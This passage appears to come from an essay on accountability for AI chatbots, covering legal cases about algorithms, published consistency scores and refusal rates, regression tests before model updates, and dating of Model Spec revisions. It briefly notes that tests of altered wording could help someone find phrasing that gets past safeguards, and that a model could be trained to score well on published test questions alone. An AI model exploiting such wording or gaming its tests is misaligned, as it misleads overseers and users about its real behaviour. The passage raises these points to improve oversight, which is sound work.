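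In Stewart's survey of 168 legal cases about algorithms, people who obtained some evidence about the system won 101 of their 109 finished cases, while those who obtained none won one of 11. Stewart warns that the difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach court. The survey's coding may also exaggerate it, because claimants who could make specific, testable claims about the system were counted as having partial access, and they probably already had stronger cases.

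Comparing outcomes across many applicants allowed the US employment regulator to see that iTutorGroup's hiring software filtered out people over 55. The regulator obtained a $365,000 settlement from the company.

A right to test altered details could also help someone seeking dangerous information find the wording that gets past the safeguards. Stewart suggests that licensed representatives should do the testing in high-risk areas.

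### Published figures and tests before updates

A company could publish its system's consistency score, along with the refusal rate and other details readers need to interpret it. Publishing the exact test questions would help outsiders check the figures, but the company could then train its model to do well on those questions alone.

OpenAI already publishes a related measure, a set of tests for how well its models follow the Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). The tests use a small number of representative examples to cover as many of the document's rules as possible. This is a sensible way to find rules that a model neglects, but a few examples of each rule reveal little about whether the model applies that rule consistently across many wordings.

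Software companies routinely run regression tests, which check whether an update has broken something that used to work. For a chatbot, the company would send the same requests to the old and new models and examine every decision that changed. Comparing only the overall refusal rates could miss these changes, because new refusals could cancel out new answers.

The company also needs to know how many changes to expect by chance. Suppose the old and new models decide 90 of 1,000 requests differently, but two runs of the old model differ on 40. Chance could explain almost half of the changes. Reviewers could rerun the 90 requests to see which changes persist, then check whether each of those follows from a new rule, corrects an old mistake or has no good explanation. These checks would delay the update, and a company that treated every change as a failure would also keep the old model's mistakes.

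Users would still need to know when a change took effect. OpenAI dates each revision of the Model Spec, but it usually writes the document to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and it admits that training may lag behind. Users therefore can't tell from the date whether the chatbot has started to follow a revision. A list of the kinds of request that each new model handles differently from the previous one would be more useful.
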